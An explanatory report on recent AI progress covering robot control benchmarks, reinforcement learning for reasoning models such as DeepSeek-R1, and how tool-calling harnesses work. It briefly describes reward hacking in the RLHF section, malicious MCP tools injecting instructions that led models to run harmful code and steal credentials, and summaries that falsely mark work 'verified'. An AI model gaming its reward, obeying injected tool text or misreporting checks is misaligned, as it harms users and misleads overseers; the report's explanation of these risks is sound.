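Robots add the difficulty of choosing continuous actions. A click selects one of a finite number of pixels, but a motor command is a set of real numbers, and Luo and colleagues point out that a policy cannot list and compare every possible value. Policies for continuous actions usually output the mean and spread of a probability distribution instead. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which use a language model to turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, also face this problem.

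*RT-2* (2023), from Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind, represented robot movements as text. It encoded changes in the robot's position and rotation, and the opening of its gripper, as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The team then trained a model that already understood images and text on a mix of robot demonstrations and web data. In unfamiliar conditions RT-2 succeeded about 62% of the time, against 32% for an earlier model without that web training. When asked for an improvised hammer, it chose a rock. The web training helped it choose objects but taught it no new motions, and the team stated that its physical skills were limited to those shown in the robot demonstrations.

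*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how far that limit still holds. It has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and 18 tasks on real robots. The simulated tasks test memory, precision, long sequences, and robustness to new scenes and instructions. The benchmark reports a success rate, which counts only completed tasks, and a score that gives credit for partial progress. The team trained 30 existing robot policies, most of them recent VLAs, on 3,500 demonstrations and compared them with expert human operators in virtual reality.

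The best policy completed 8.8% of the tasks, compared with 76% for the experts. Changing the background, lighting, clutter and objects cut that policy's score on one group of tasks from 22.0 to 1.6. Eight tasks had new instructions: the training data showed the necessary skills but never those goals. No policy scored above 1.7% on these tasks, while the experts scored 80%. Although these systems included language models, they mostly reproduced the demonstrations.

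A fixed production line makes far smaller demands of this kind, because much the same parts appear in much the same place all day. According to PYMNTS, Gemini Robotics 2.5, a newer model from Google DeepMind, sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96% success rate. This result from a working factory counts for more than a laboratory demonstration, but it is evidence of reliability at only one job, and its value to Mercedes-Benz also depends on how often staff had to step in.

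### General models at the controls

A general model can also control a robot without any training on demonstrations. Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic had language models control simulated walking robots, a robotic arm and a real robot dog. The level of control ranged from setting motor torques directly, to writing control code, to steering a robot that could already walk. Progress at the easier levels has been fast. In August 2025, Ilie, Freeman and Troy found that Claude Opus 4.1 could help people program a robot dog but could not do the tasks alone, because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

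Libnanews' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) dates the model's release to 9 November 2026 and notes that it accepts text and images but outputs only text. It therefore needs a harness to control a robot, meaning software that runs the model's commands and manages its input. In the announcement, which thezvi quotes, Anthropic claims that the model is substantially better at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. Anthropic also says that on RoboDojo, Fable 5.2 beat other frontier models on the same harness and "most AI systems built specifically to control robots".

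The word "most" implies that some specialised systems did better. A model with no explicit training on a particular robot task may still have trained on other robot tasks, simulators or spatial puzzles.

In the closest independent check, *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon but not Fable 5.2. Their harness gives the models camera images, a way to run code and direct control of the arm's motion, but no ready-made routines for grasping or placing. On RoboDojo they used Opus 5.5 with colour images only. They also let it practise and save notes and code in a folder, while its parameters stayed fixed.

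| System on the simulated RoboDojo tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Best of the 30 robot policies, July 2026 | 8.8% |
| Opus 5.5, first attempt, no demonstrations | 26.4% |
| Opus 5.5 after one attempt at each of the 42 tasks | 57.6% |
| Q0-Preview, top of the public leaderboard in early November | 68.9% |
| Expert human operators | 76.0% |
| Opus 5.5 after up to 48 practice attempts per task | 84.1% |

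The 26.4% success rate measures the model's untrained ability. It is three times what the best specialised policy achieved in July, but the model still failed nearly three attempts in four. The 84.1% reflects how quickly the model can learn a known task. It slightly overstates this because the team ran the practice five times per task and tested the memory from the most successful run, although the test used new layouts.

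Gains were larger on RoboLab-120, another simulated benchmark, where the harness also supplied depth and camera calibration. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded on its first attempt in 85.6% of episodes and Opus 5.5 in 82.8%, compared with 49.2% for the best VLA. On a physical arm, Opus 5.5 completed 104 of 108 trials, while the two specialised policies completed 49 and 30. The comparison is a little uneven because the harness let the model recover from errors that ended the other policies' trials. Without that help, Opus 5.5 completed 94 trials, nearly twice as many as the better specialised policy.

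Some of its solutions look like the transfer that RT-2 lacked. When a mustard bottle stood 4 cm out of reach, the model used a wooden spoon to tip it closer. But successful trials took 280 seconds on average, including 211 seconds waiting for the model to reason, while the specialised policies averaged 44 and 62 seconds on the trials they completed. Bagherieh and colleagues themselves say the method is not yet practical. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the main academic conference on robot learning in November 2026, found that the year's gains were hard for a non-expert to notice and that general-purpose robots remained a long way off.

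### Does training on images improve reasoning about text?

When Bagherieh and colleagues replaced a robot controller's images with written descriptions, the success rate of Opus 5.5 on RoboLab-120 fell from 82.8% to 36.8%, so the images carried information that the descriptions lacked. Because the experiment tested the model's input, it gives little evidence about whether training on images makes a model better at problems that come entirely in words.

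A clean test of what images add would train the same network twice on the same text, once with pictures and once without, and then test both versions on text. This would double the enormous cost of training a frontier model, so the evidence comes from smaller models. Yun, Sun and Pavlick ran such comparisons in *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?* (2021) and found no significant advantage for the models trained on images or video, even on knowledge about physical objects.

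In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025), Qin, Varghese and colleagues compared pairs of language models, one of which had been trained further with images. They asked both models, in text, questions that depend on knowing, for instance, that a dog is an animal. The image-trained versions often did better, but the two versions hardly differed when the team tested their category knowledge directly. Training with images had helped the models apply facts they already had. This improved their text-only performance, but the effect was small compared with the changes that Harnad's argument might lead one to expect.

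Comparisons between companies' models are much weaker evidence. Cuarto Poder's *Dan cuerpo a Openclaw* reports that Gemini did best at programming robots on the CaP-X benchmark, and suggests this may be because Google emphasises training with several media. Gemini 4 Argon also led Opus 5.5 on RoboLab-120, but by less than three points, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The two models also differ in many other ways.

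Models can also reason well in text while having poor vision. On *BabyVision* (2026), a set of 388 visual problems that depend very little on language, the best model tested scored 49.7%, below six-year-old children, while adults averaged 94.1%. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could solve many image problems that the previous year's models could not. Those earlier models had struggled to read a clock face or count objects. The newer models' geometric reasoning was still on a par with young children's. Models of that period were already far better than most adults at programming, so that kind of reasoning does not require good vision. Understanding AI also concludes that such uneven progress suggests truly general intelligence might still be far away.

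Newer figures suggest the gap is closing, though they come from interested parties. Diario TI's *Claude pasa del código al hardware* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69% on a test of laying out circuit boards, where components must fit and connections must not cross, against 25% for Fable 5. Diode, which wrote the test, has a commercial relationship with Anthropic, and nobody independent has checked the result.

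## How did reinforcement learning produce models that reason?

Understanding AI describes how Stephane Ross fixed his racing network, which could not recover from its own mistakes. He let the network drive, recorded the buttons he would have pressed in each situation it got into, and retrained it on those corrections. After a few laps it stayed on the road. This approach is impractical for language models because no company could hire enough people to correct every mistake a model can make. Reinforcement learning requires less human work because the model makes its own attempts and the trainer supplies only a score for each. The result therefore depends heavily on where the scores come from.

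### Learning from human preferences

In 2022 OpenAI used RL to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with scores based on human preferences. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, divide the method into three stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good example answers. Next, people compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, the language model trains by RL to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

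The method works because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. But the reward model only approximates the judgements of the people it learned from, and RL pushes the language model towards whatever scores well, including answers that exploit the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using one large reward model in place of human raters and training smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, the score from that model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose and then fell.

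Developers can slow this down by penalising the language model for drifting far from its starting point, but they also have to stop early. The Chinese company DeepSeek used preference scores in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of RL, because training on them for longer led to reward hacking. A learned judge therefore limits how much RL a developer can usefully do.

### Checking answers automatically

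In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts the same question several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The program may compare the answer to a maths problem with the known one, or run the model's code against a set of tests. These checks are much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so training can continue for thousands of steps.

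The check still has to be good, because a wrong program can pass a weak test suite. DeepSeek had to create its own tests for some contest problems because the contest sites keep theirs private. It had a model write candidate tests, threw out those that known correct solutions failed, and kept those that caught known wrong solutions. It also left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because proofs are hard to check.

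The training rule is close to the one AlphaGo used, with tokens in place of moves and a number called the advantage in place of the game's result. If the model makes $G$ attempts $o_1, \dots, o_G$ at a question $q$, the basic update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\partial \theta}$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole attempt and $A_i$ is its advantage. The log-probability of an attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token in an attempt gets a push in the same direction. As in AlphaGo, a wrong step in a successful solution becomes more likely along with the right ones.

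Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, computes the advantage by comparing each attempt with the others on the same question. With $r_i$ for the reward of attempt $i$,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct, so two rewards are 1 and six are 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

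If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better final results when they dropped such questions from each batch, and better still when they permanently removed any question the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

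The same fact explains why RL needs a good base model. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. For a network with random parameters, the chance is practically zero, so it would have nothing to learn from. As a model improves, it occasionally solves problems that were previously out of reach, and those problems become useful for training.

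GRPO's main appeal is that it takes less memory and tuning than PPO, the standard earlier algorithm. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the language model, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer, which is hard when the model may later contradict what it has written. DeepSeek found that PPO could nearly match GRPO after careful tuning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO's drawback is that it often needs far more attempts per prompt, because it judges each attempt only by comparing it with the others in its group.

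### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

The first public reasoning model was o1-preview, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the finished o1 solved 74.4% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, in a single attempt. GPT-4o solved 9.3% according to the results table and 12% according to the main text. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, the rating rose from 808 for GPT-4o to 1,673 for o1. Gains were smaller where long reasoning matters less. On the 57-subject exam that DeepMind had used to compare Chinchilla and Gopher, the score rose from 88.0% to 90.8%, and human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some writing tasks.

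OpenAI reportedly built o1 on GPT-4o's base model. It attributed o1's reasoning to a large-scale RL algorithm but published neither the algorithm nor the training data. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released a comparable model and explained its training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) first describes an experimental version, R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters, with no example solutions to imitate. The prompt required only that the model write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers. The model was rewarded for answering correctly and for following this format. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

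R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when the team took the most common answer from several attempts. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports a single-attempt score of 71.0%, from the results DeepSeek first published.

The model's answers also grew steadily longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) finds that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the points where the model reconsiders its reasoning.

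Nobody showed R1-Zero how to do this during RL, but it probably did not start from nothing. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some answers by OpenAI's models that had ended up on web pages. RL therefore had plenty of material to select from. Researchers still disagree about whether RL can add abilities or only bring out existing ones.

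R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same solution. DeepSeek therefore trained R1, the version it meant people to use, in four stages that alternated imitation with RL. The intermediate versions show what each stage contributed:

| Version | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Chat quality (ArenaHard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
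| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9% | 1,444 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | SFT on a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0% | 1,534 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | RL, mainly on checkable problems | 74.0% | 1,687 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | SFT on reasoning and general examples | 78.1% | 1,746 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | RL with automatic checks and reward models | 79.8% | 2,029 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero is a separate model, and the other four rows are successive stages of R1's training. Dev1 was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions but much worse at mathematics, and the next round of RL recovered most of the loss in mathematics. The largest late gain in chat quality came in the final stage, when DeepSeek brought back the learned judge for questions that no program can check. Verifiable rewards had produced most of the reasoning ability but did little for qualities that depend on taste.

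R1 improved only modestly at software engineering, because slow tests had kept DeepSeek from applying much RL to it. It also couldn't use tools, so given the accounting program's bug report, it could reason at length about any code in the prompt but couldn't open another file or run the tests.

### Why longer reasoning helps, and what it costs

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to spread the work over many tokens and write down intermediate results to use later. GPT-3 often failed at addition because it didn't carry a 1, and a model that writes out each carry has a much easier task. Writing more tokens also gives the model room to notice a mistake and try another approach.

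After 8,200 steps of training R1-Zero, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both the length of the model's answers and its score jumped. When Khatri and colleagues raised their limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, their model improved more slowly at first but ended up with a higher score.

A developer can also use more computation by running several attempts and choosing among them. Voting among 64 attempts raised o1's AIME score from 74.4% to 83.3%, and the score reached 93% when a learned scoring function was used to choose from 1,000. Voting among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Voting helps most when the right answer is already the most common, so it can't replace better reasoning within each attempt.

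The drawback is that users pay for the longer reasoning in every answer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL had added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, but had let them make good use of chains of reasoning about 30 times as long. Most of the improvement came from the longer chains, which made answers about 30 times as expensive. The increase matters because the leading companies already spend more on running their models than on training them. Some of that spending is wasted, since R1 still wrote needlessly long solutions to simple questions.

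*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, argues that this cost falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three, or about five a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten a year, but says this may be too optimistic because small models trained to imitate larger ones often look better on benchmarks than they are in use.

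### How returns grow with RL compute

RL had nothing comparable to the scaling laws for pretraining until Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question, where a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip. They trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and measured its success rate on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The success rate $R$ after an amount of RL compute $C$ followed an S-shaped curve:

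$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the success rate at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs. With $B = 2$, the model has made 50% of its gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% at twice that compute and 99% at ten times. Pretraining loss, by contrast, follows a power law with no such plateau in the range Kaplan's team studied.

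Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and the extrapolated curve closely matched the results up to 100,000. They also found that the ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, using a more precise number format in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better early on had lower ceilings. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute, which suggests that the starting model matters as much as the amount of RL.

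Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this suggestion on chess, where they could afford to vary both stages. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then taught them by SFT to write out possible continuations before moving. RL followed, on puzzles with a reward of 1 only if every move was correct. Few of their RL runs got near a ceiling, so they used a simpler formula that approximates the middle of the S-curve by a straight line:

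$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

The reference values come from one point on the run, and $B$ is now the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of RL, and models trained on more games had a larger $B$. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of the total budget for RL grew from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

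Shen and colleagues varied pretraining and RL separately, so Mowshowitz's objection to OpenAI's evidence on pretraining loss doesn't apply to their results. However, their models are tiny by commercial standards, and the only check outside chess found the same pattern in a single 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text.

The choice between the two formulas matters most for forecasts, because the straight line keeps rising while the S-curve flattens. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued training to about twice the compute. Both formulas fitted the early data almost perfectly. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off, as the S-curve predicted.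 Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning, so a curve fitted to one kind of problem may not hold for another. The test also only doubled the compute, which is a small increase compared with those companies have made between models.

### Is RL an inefficient use of compute?

Ord thinks the returns on RL compute are poor. His evidence is two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1, which plot the AIME score against compute on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the compute for answering by 100 raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while multiplying RL compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so Ord concludes that RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more compute for answering. Taken literally, the 33% and 66% figures imply a factor of about 4,000, and a later chart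 for o3 implies about 7,000, so 10,000 is a high, rounded estimate.

Ord also gives a reason to expect this. In pretraining, a model has a target to learn from at every token of text, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

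RL nonetheless improved models with little added compute at first, because it began from almost nothing. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's RL took only 3.75% of the compute of its pretraining. At that level, using ten times as much compute for RL adds about a third to the total. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord argued in 2025 that companies were close to that point, which xAI's Grok 4 appeared to have reached already. He estimated that a gain as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL compute, which is unaffordable.

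Epoch AI agrees that RL's gains come largely through longer outputs and that, for tasks a model can already solve, using more compute to answer is often the better use of it. Its main objection is that Ord had to infer the scale of OpenAI's charts from a few points, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis. Better methods can also change the slope. Epoch AI notes that in experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as ordinary GRPO. This shows that Ord's ratio isn't fixed, but the comparison used far less compute than o1, so it doesn't show what the ratio is now.

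Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled, leaving longer reasoning as the only practical way to turn more compute into better results. If OpenAI's published losses are right, that assumption stopped being true in early 2026. If the chess result also holds for large models, a better base model gains more from RL, so Ord's million-fold estimate, which he derived from o1 and o3, would be too pessimistic for newer models.

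## How does a language model use tools?

DeepSeek-R1 could not use tools, but a model does not need a different kind of network to use them. A language model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes instructions in that text, and other software carries them out.

### The tool-call loop

The developer puts a list of tools into the model's input, ahead of the user's request. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary English and the arguments it accepts, usually in a data format called JSON. The model then either answers in plain text or writes a call in the same format, such as `{"name": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "pytest"}}`. The harness detects the call, pauses the model, runs the command and adds the result to the end of the text. The model then continues from the longer text. This repeats until the model writes a reply that contains no call.

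Lambert points out in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* that the model never connects to anything. Training has taught it to write calls that match the tools' descriptions and to expect results in return. Because the descriptions are only text, a developer can offer a tool that the model was not trained on. Many providers block any token that would break the JSON format, which guarantees that a call is well-formed but not that it makes sense.

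A model might repair the accounting program as follows. The import code reads the file into a list of rows, takes the first row as the column headings and turns the rest into records.

| Step | Call that the model writes | Result that the harness adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the project's files | `importer.py`, `ledger.py`, `tests/` |
| 2 | Read `importer.py` | The code, including `header = rows[0]` and, below it, a loop over `rows[1:]` |
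| 3 | Add a test that imports an empty file, and run it | `IndexError: list index out of range` |
| 4 | Change the line to `header = rows.pop(0) if rows else []` | File saved |
| 5 | Run all the tests | 39 passed, 2 failed: `expected 3 records, got 2` and `expected total 450, got 300` |
| 6 | Change the line to `header = rows[0] if rows else []` | File saved |
| 7 | Run all the tests | 41 passed |

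Step 3 confirms that the program crashes because an empty file produces an empty list, which has no first row. The edit in step 4 stops the crash but introduces a worse bug. `pop` removes the headings from the list, and the loop below still skips a row, so the program would silently drop the first invoice of every file. The two failed tests point to a missing record, and the model corrects the line.

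The model's parameters don't change during the repair. The model keeps track of its work only because its input for each new call includes the full record of earlier calls and results.

### WebGPT, ReAct and Toolformer

OpenAI built an early version of this loop in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search, follow a link, scroll and quote a passage. GPT-3 hadn't been trained to use these commands, so the team recorded people answering questions with the same browser and trained the model to imitate about 6,000 of these demonstrations. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to choose one. Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time.

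The next year, in *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) got similar behaviour from a model without further training. They put a few worked examples into the prompt of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. Each example cycled through a written thought, an action such as a Wikipedia search, and the result. This raised accuracy at checking factual claims to 60.9%, from 56.3% with written reasoning alone, but accuracy was slightly lower on questions that combine several facts (27.4% against 29.4%). In a hand-checked sample, invented facts caused 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none with ReAct. ReAct's most common failure was faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same thought and action.

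Agents still use this pattern, although some of the early evidence for it was weaker than it looked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) retested ReAct on a text game about household tasks, where it had shown some of its largest gains. Performance depended mostly on how similar the examples in the prompt were to the test task, and replacing words with synonyms could lower it.

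Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, found a way to teach tool use with almost no human examples. They prompted GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to insert possible tool calls into ordinary text. The tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. Their program ran every call and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict. Let $L^{+}$ be the loss on the next few tokens when the model has seen the call and its result. Let $L^{-}$ be the loss without the result, either with the call or with no call at all, whichever is lower. The program keeps the call if

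$$L^{-} - L^{+} \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. Suppose a text reports that 400 of 1,400 people passed a test, or 29%. A calculator call that returns 0.29 just before "29%" makes that number much easier to predict, so the call stays. A calendar call in the same place wouldn't help, and the program would delete it. The team then trained GPT-J on the annotated text by ordinary next-token prediction. The resulting model beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, at filling in missing facts. But Schick and colleagues allowed it only one call per input, so it couldn't try again after a bad result.

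AI companies then built tool calling into their products. In June 2023 OpenAI let developers send tool descriptions with a request and receive structured calls back. In 2025 its o3 model could call tools in the middle of its reasoning. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* that the field moved from prompting to training because long prompts were slow and expensive and the agents often failed on complex tasks. More recently, developers have turned to reinforcement learning.

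Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to reduce the number of connectors needed between AI applications and outside services. Without a shared standard, connecting five applications to 20 services would require 100 separate connectors. With MCP, each service needs one server, a small program that lists its tools in a standard form, and each application needs one client that can read such lists, for 25 pieces of software in all.

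The protocol also widens a security problem already present in the loop. Tool descriptions and results enter the model's input as text, just as the user's instructions do, so a malicious tool can add its own instructions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which MCP tools got leading models to run harmful code and steal passwords or other credentials.

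### Why running code works as a general-purpose tool

A calculator only does arithmetic and a calendar only gives the date, so a developer who relies on such tools has to add one for each new kind of job. A tool that runs code can do both jobs, as well as rename a thousand files, search a database or start another program. Lambert calls it the most general tool of all. He gives the example of printing π to 50 digits. The model writes a short program that uses a known formula, and the computer calculates the digits, so the model doesn't have to recall them. One line of code can also do the five-digit sums that GPT-3 usually got wrong.

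Code suits language models for other reasons too. Pretraining text contains a lot of code, so a model can write programs before it learns any tool format. When a program fails, the error message usually shows which line caused the problem, which helps the model fix it. A model can also write a tool that it lacks, as Claude Fable 5 did when it built its own screenshot mechanism. Later, Willison gave Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes and asked for the source of a beep. The system located it to within about 40 cm.

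### What the harness does

The loop takes about a dozen lines of code. Most of the code in a modern harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, handles problems that arise in long tasks.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a single test log may be thousands of lines long. The harness therefore shortens long results and shows large files a page at a time. When the record approaches the limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. An agent can also save notes to a file and reread them later. For a large job, it can start a sub-agent, which is another run of a model with an empty record and a narrow task, such as finding every place that calls the import function. Only the sub-agent's short answer goes into the main record. The harness also controls which files and websites the agent can reach and which actions need the user's approval.

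Each way of saving space can lose information. Wang and colleagues warn that a summary can change "not checked" to "verified", so the model has no reason to go back and check.

Harnesses also differ in how many decisions they leave to the model. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, contrast pipeline agents, in which hand-written software sets the order of the steps, with model-native agents, in which the model chooses each action. A pipeline for fixing bugs might always search for the relevant file, ask the model for a patch, run the tests and allow three more attempts. With $\pi_\theta$ for the model's own policy and $a$ for the action, Sang and colleagues write the two designs as

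$$\text{pipeline: } a = f_{\text{pipeline}}(\pi_\theta) \qquad \text{model-native: } \pi_{\text{agent}} \equiv \pi_\theta$$

The first version of Google's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, followed a pipeline. OpenAI's product of the same name used a version of o3 trained to choose its own searches. A pipeline is easier to inspect, but it fails on cases its script doesn't cover, such as a bug in the tests. Even in a model-native agent, the harness still determines what to trim and what to forbid, so the second formula is an idealisation.

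### Same model, different harness

If the harness affects what a model sees and can do, the same model should score differently in different harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

Some evidence suggests that the harness matters less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness, while the much stronger Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. That second range mixes two models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) also found that for models with openly available parameters, the harness affected cost more than accuracy. But *Position* (2026) lists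 scores for the newer Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, that differ by 20 points or more between harnesses. The size of the effect also depends on the tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely harnesses agree on which models are best, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on a benchmark of reproducing research and 0.15 on one of web browsing, though the uncertainty around the lower figure is wide.

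A harness can also influence how a model approaches a task. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of the research benchmark, agents could either repair the existing code or rewrite it. Agents running in Codex chose repair 82% of the time, compared with 49% in another harness. On problems where agents tried both, repairs succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 68% for rewrites.

A model's success also depends on how familiar it is with the tools. Lambert describes an NVIDIA experiment in which one model solved 3.8% of a set of software tasks in the Codex harness and 34.6% in another called Qwen Code. Reinforcement learning inside each harness raised the Codex score to 26.4% and the Qwen Code score only to 35.2%. Much of the gain in Codex therefore came from learning to use unfamiliar tools, since the model could already solve many of the same problems in Qwen Code.

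### Do errors compound?

A common argument against long-running agents is that errors compound. If a task needs $N$ steps, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^N$. At 99% reliability per step, the chance of success falls below half at 69 steps, to about 37% at 100 steps, and to about 1 in 23,000 at 1,000 steps.

The calculation assumes that every mistake is fatal. In the repair of the accounting program, step 4 was a mistake and the task still succeeded. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) allows for this by replacing $p$ with an effective reliability:

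$$p' = p(1 - fb) + (1 - p)\,cr$$

Here $c$ is the chance that the agent notices a mistake, and $r$ is the chance that it then fixes the mistake. Checking can also do harm. The agent wrongly suspects a correct step with probability $f$, and its correction then breaks that step with probability $b$.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured the repair rate in *When to Intervene?*, using 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs of agents operating desktop programs and websites. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of the errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, usually within two or three steps. If $cr$ is 0.548 and there are no false alarms, per-step reliability rises from 99% to 99.55%, and a 100-step task succeeds 64% of the time instead of 37%. If the agent also suspects 2% of its correct steps and breaks half of those, the success rate falls to 23%, which is worse than not checking.

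Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of desktop errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released seven months later, recovered from 65.9%. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably account for some of that difference, since they make both recovery and success more likely.

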